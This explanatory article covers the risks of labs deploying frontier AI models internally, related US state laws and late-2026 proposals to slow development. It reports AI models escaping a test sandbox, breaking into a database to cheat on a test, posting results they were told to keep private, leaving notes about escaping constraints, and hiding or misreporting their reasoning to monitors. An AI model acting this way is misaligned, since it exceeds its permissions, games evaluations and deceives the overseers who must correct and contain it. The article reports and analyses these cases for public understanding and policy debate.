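OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models cheated by escaping the company's isolated test environment and breaking into a Hugging Face database that held answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that the agents had built their own message board, and that Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes during internal testing.

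The day before it announced the breach, OpenAI described the failures that had led it to pause its model for long-running tasks. In one, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, found a way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI later improved its safeguards and put the model back into internal use. It disclosed the posting at least ten weeks after it happened and about two months after celebrating the model's mathematical results.

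The Hugging Face breach is weak evidence of how the models behave in everyday use, because testers had removed the guardrails and given the models a hacking task. But a developer needs such tests to find out what a model can do, whether or not it plans to release the model. Withholding the model from the public therefore would not prevent such an accident. Better isolation might prevent one, and a decision not to train the model would. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a test flight in which the aircraft crashes onto people who were not on board.

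Employees are another risk. Staff who test models often work with helpful-only versions, so a malicious insider could get help that the public version would refuse, or use a model to steal its own weights. Someone who broke into the company's network might be able to do the same.

Sabotage of research would be harder to notice than an escape. A model could change some numbers in an experiment or hide an inconvenient result, and researchers might not detect it because they don't know the right answer in advance. According to Transformer, such sabotage is more likely to come from a model that tries too hard to complete its instructions than from one that wants to do harm. It cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model used internally had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about getting free of the company's constraints.

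The danger grows as companies hand more of their own work to models. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 to generate data and write software, though Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company describing it as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. A model like this can affect later products used by millions of people who never had the chance to examine the model.

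Supporters of internal use can reply that a company has far fewer users to watch, can record everything they do and can cut off access at once. OpenAI did cut off access to the model that posted on GitHub, although this hindered some of its own research. Anthropic argued in August that the safeguards described in its risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Keeping a model internal clearly reduces the risk of misuse by strangers compared with selling it. Whether it also limits harm from the model's own conduct depends on containment and monitoring, and OpenAI's July disclosures described two separate containment failures.

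### Abilities that nobody else can inspect

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing but that cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. If Anthropic had kept the discovery secret, it would have known of a weakness that users of the standards could not prepare for.

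Keeping models internal lets a few companies hold abilities that affect everyone else and decide alone who may use or study them. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes control over access to the best models as a new form of power, but identifies drawbacks in a government forcing a company to sell to its competitors. Wildeford proposes that companies disclose breakthrough capabilities when they discover them, instead of waiting for a release. This would warn the public without giving attackers the model, although attackers can learn where to look from the news that an attack is possible.

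### What the law requires

Outsiders get little information about internal models under American law. In April 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* said that the federal government required no transparency from AI companies. Three states have passed laws that mention internal use, and Transformer's article on internal deployment compares them.

| Law | What it requires for internal models | Status |
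|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published description of how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use; a review of safeguards before extensive internal use; regular confidential reports from the largest developers | In effect |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same wording on assessing risk and reviewing safeguards | Takes effect in 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside audits of whether a developer follows its own safety plan | Audits from January 2028 |

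Under California's law, the largest developers report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The reports go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, where a single adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after companies objected. The law sets no minimum standard for what a report must contain or how good the safeguards must be, and the office can't order a company to change anything. The Illinois audits will likewise check whether a company follows its plan, not whether the plan is adequate.

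These laws also set a high threshold for reporting incidents. Mackenzie Arnold, whom Transformer quotes, concluded that the Hugging Face breach would apparently not have met it under any of the three. OpenAI and Hugging Face both chose to disclose the breach. If Arnold is right, these laws would not require a developer to report a similar event to regulators.

### The Axios report of 24 November

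*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates described models that were far more capable than anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

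Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Between these positions, people were debating whether to keep future models internal, perhaps with limited outside access through products for business, science or mathematics. Several employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. In saying this, Anthropic conceded the main objection to the middle position. Its reply is also consistent with its actions, since it had already postponed training as well as release.

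The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but weaker evidence about the models. Mills does not name the models or give test results, and two dozen sources can't establish how many of the companies' employees share the view. The headline's phrase "too powerful to ever release" overstates the article, in which some insiders expect a solution. Exame points out that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI had released two GPT-6.2 models for professional use a week earlier, although these were not the systems under debate.

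Politicians reacted quickly. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, called the fears a distraction but said that if the models prove unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down".

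### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Anthropic cites a collective action problem as a reason not to stop alone, and that problem affects every company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do. By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing development.

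Any agreement would need a measure of how far each company had advanced. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a stated milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

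Pachocki also published some of OpenAI's own values, measured on its internal code. They are log-perplexities, and the second column converts them assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
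| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

He argues for limiting perplexity directly because nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity level. Tests look for abilities that people have thought of, and the benchmarks that suited GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, whereas a model's skill at predicting text keeps improving measurably. A limit would also apply during training, so it would cover models that a company never releases. He thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements in pre-training as early as 2027, too fast for monitoring methods to keep up.

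The table also suggests that a limit on perplexity would be hard to apply in practice. Between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced new mathematics, perplexity fell by only about a fifth, and Pachocki expects the next step to change its logarithm by 0.06 to 0.08. A useful limit would therefore have to be accurate to a few hundredths, but companies train and test on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki lists this problem and hopes that greater openness will help solve it. He also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity, and that small gains will mean larger increases in ability as models approach it.

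His most damaging concession is that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. The post also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may result from how perplexity was measured. It includes a METR employee's view that perplexity is still a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

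PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. His proposal is a conditional version of stopping, and the condition remains undefined until companies agree on both.

### Replies at the end of November

Amodei (2026) replied to some of these concerns on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and according to Ya Libnan he confirmed part of the Axios report. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he thinks stopping development completely would be hard to achieve and undesirable, but that companies should slow to a pace at which they can proceed safely. Besides delaying training, Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse.

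Amodei's other measure limits internal use. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security research can continue. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. If time horizons double every four months, 90 days is about three-quarters of a doubling, while 14 days is about a ninth. The longer wait would give researchers a real chance to study a model before the company uses it to build a successor. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as safety research, and that much of that work could also make models more capable.

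Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If they are right, better safeguards alone would not justify releasing such a system or using it internally.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Amodei had addressed his proposals to companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers this complaint. By contrast, the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws others into a race by taking part in it, and that its standards are too low to compensate.

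Google's position shows that the companies are far from a common pace. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact to ensure that humans always control AI. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.
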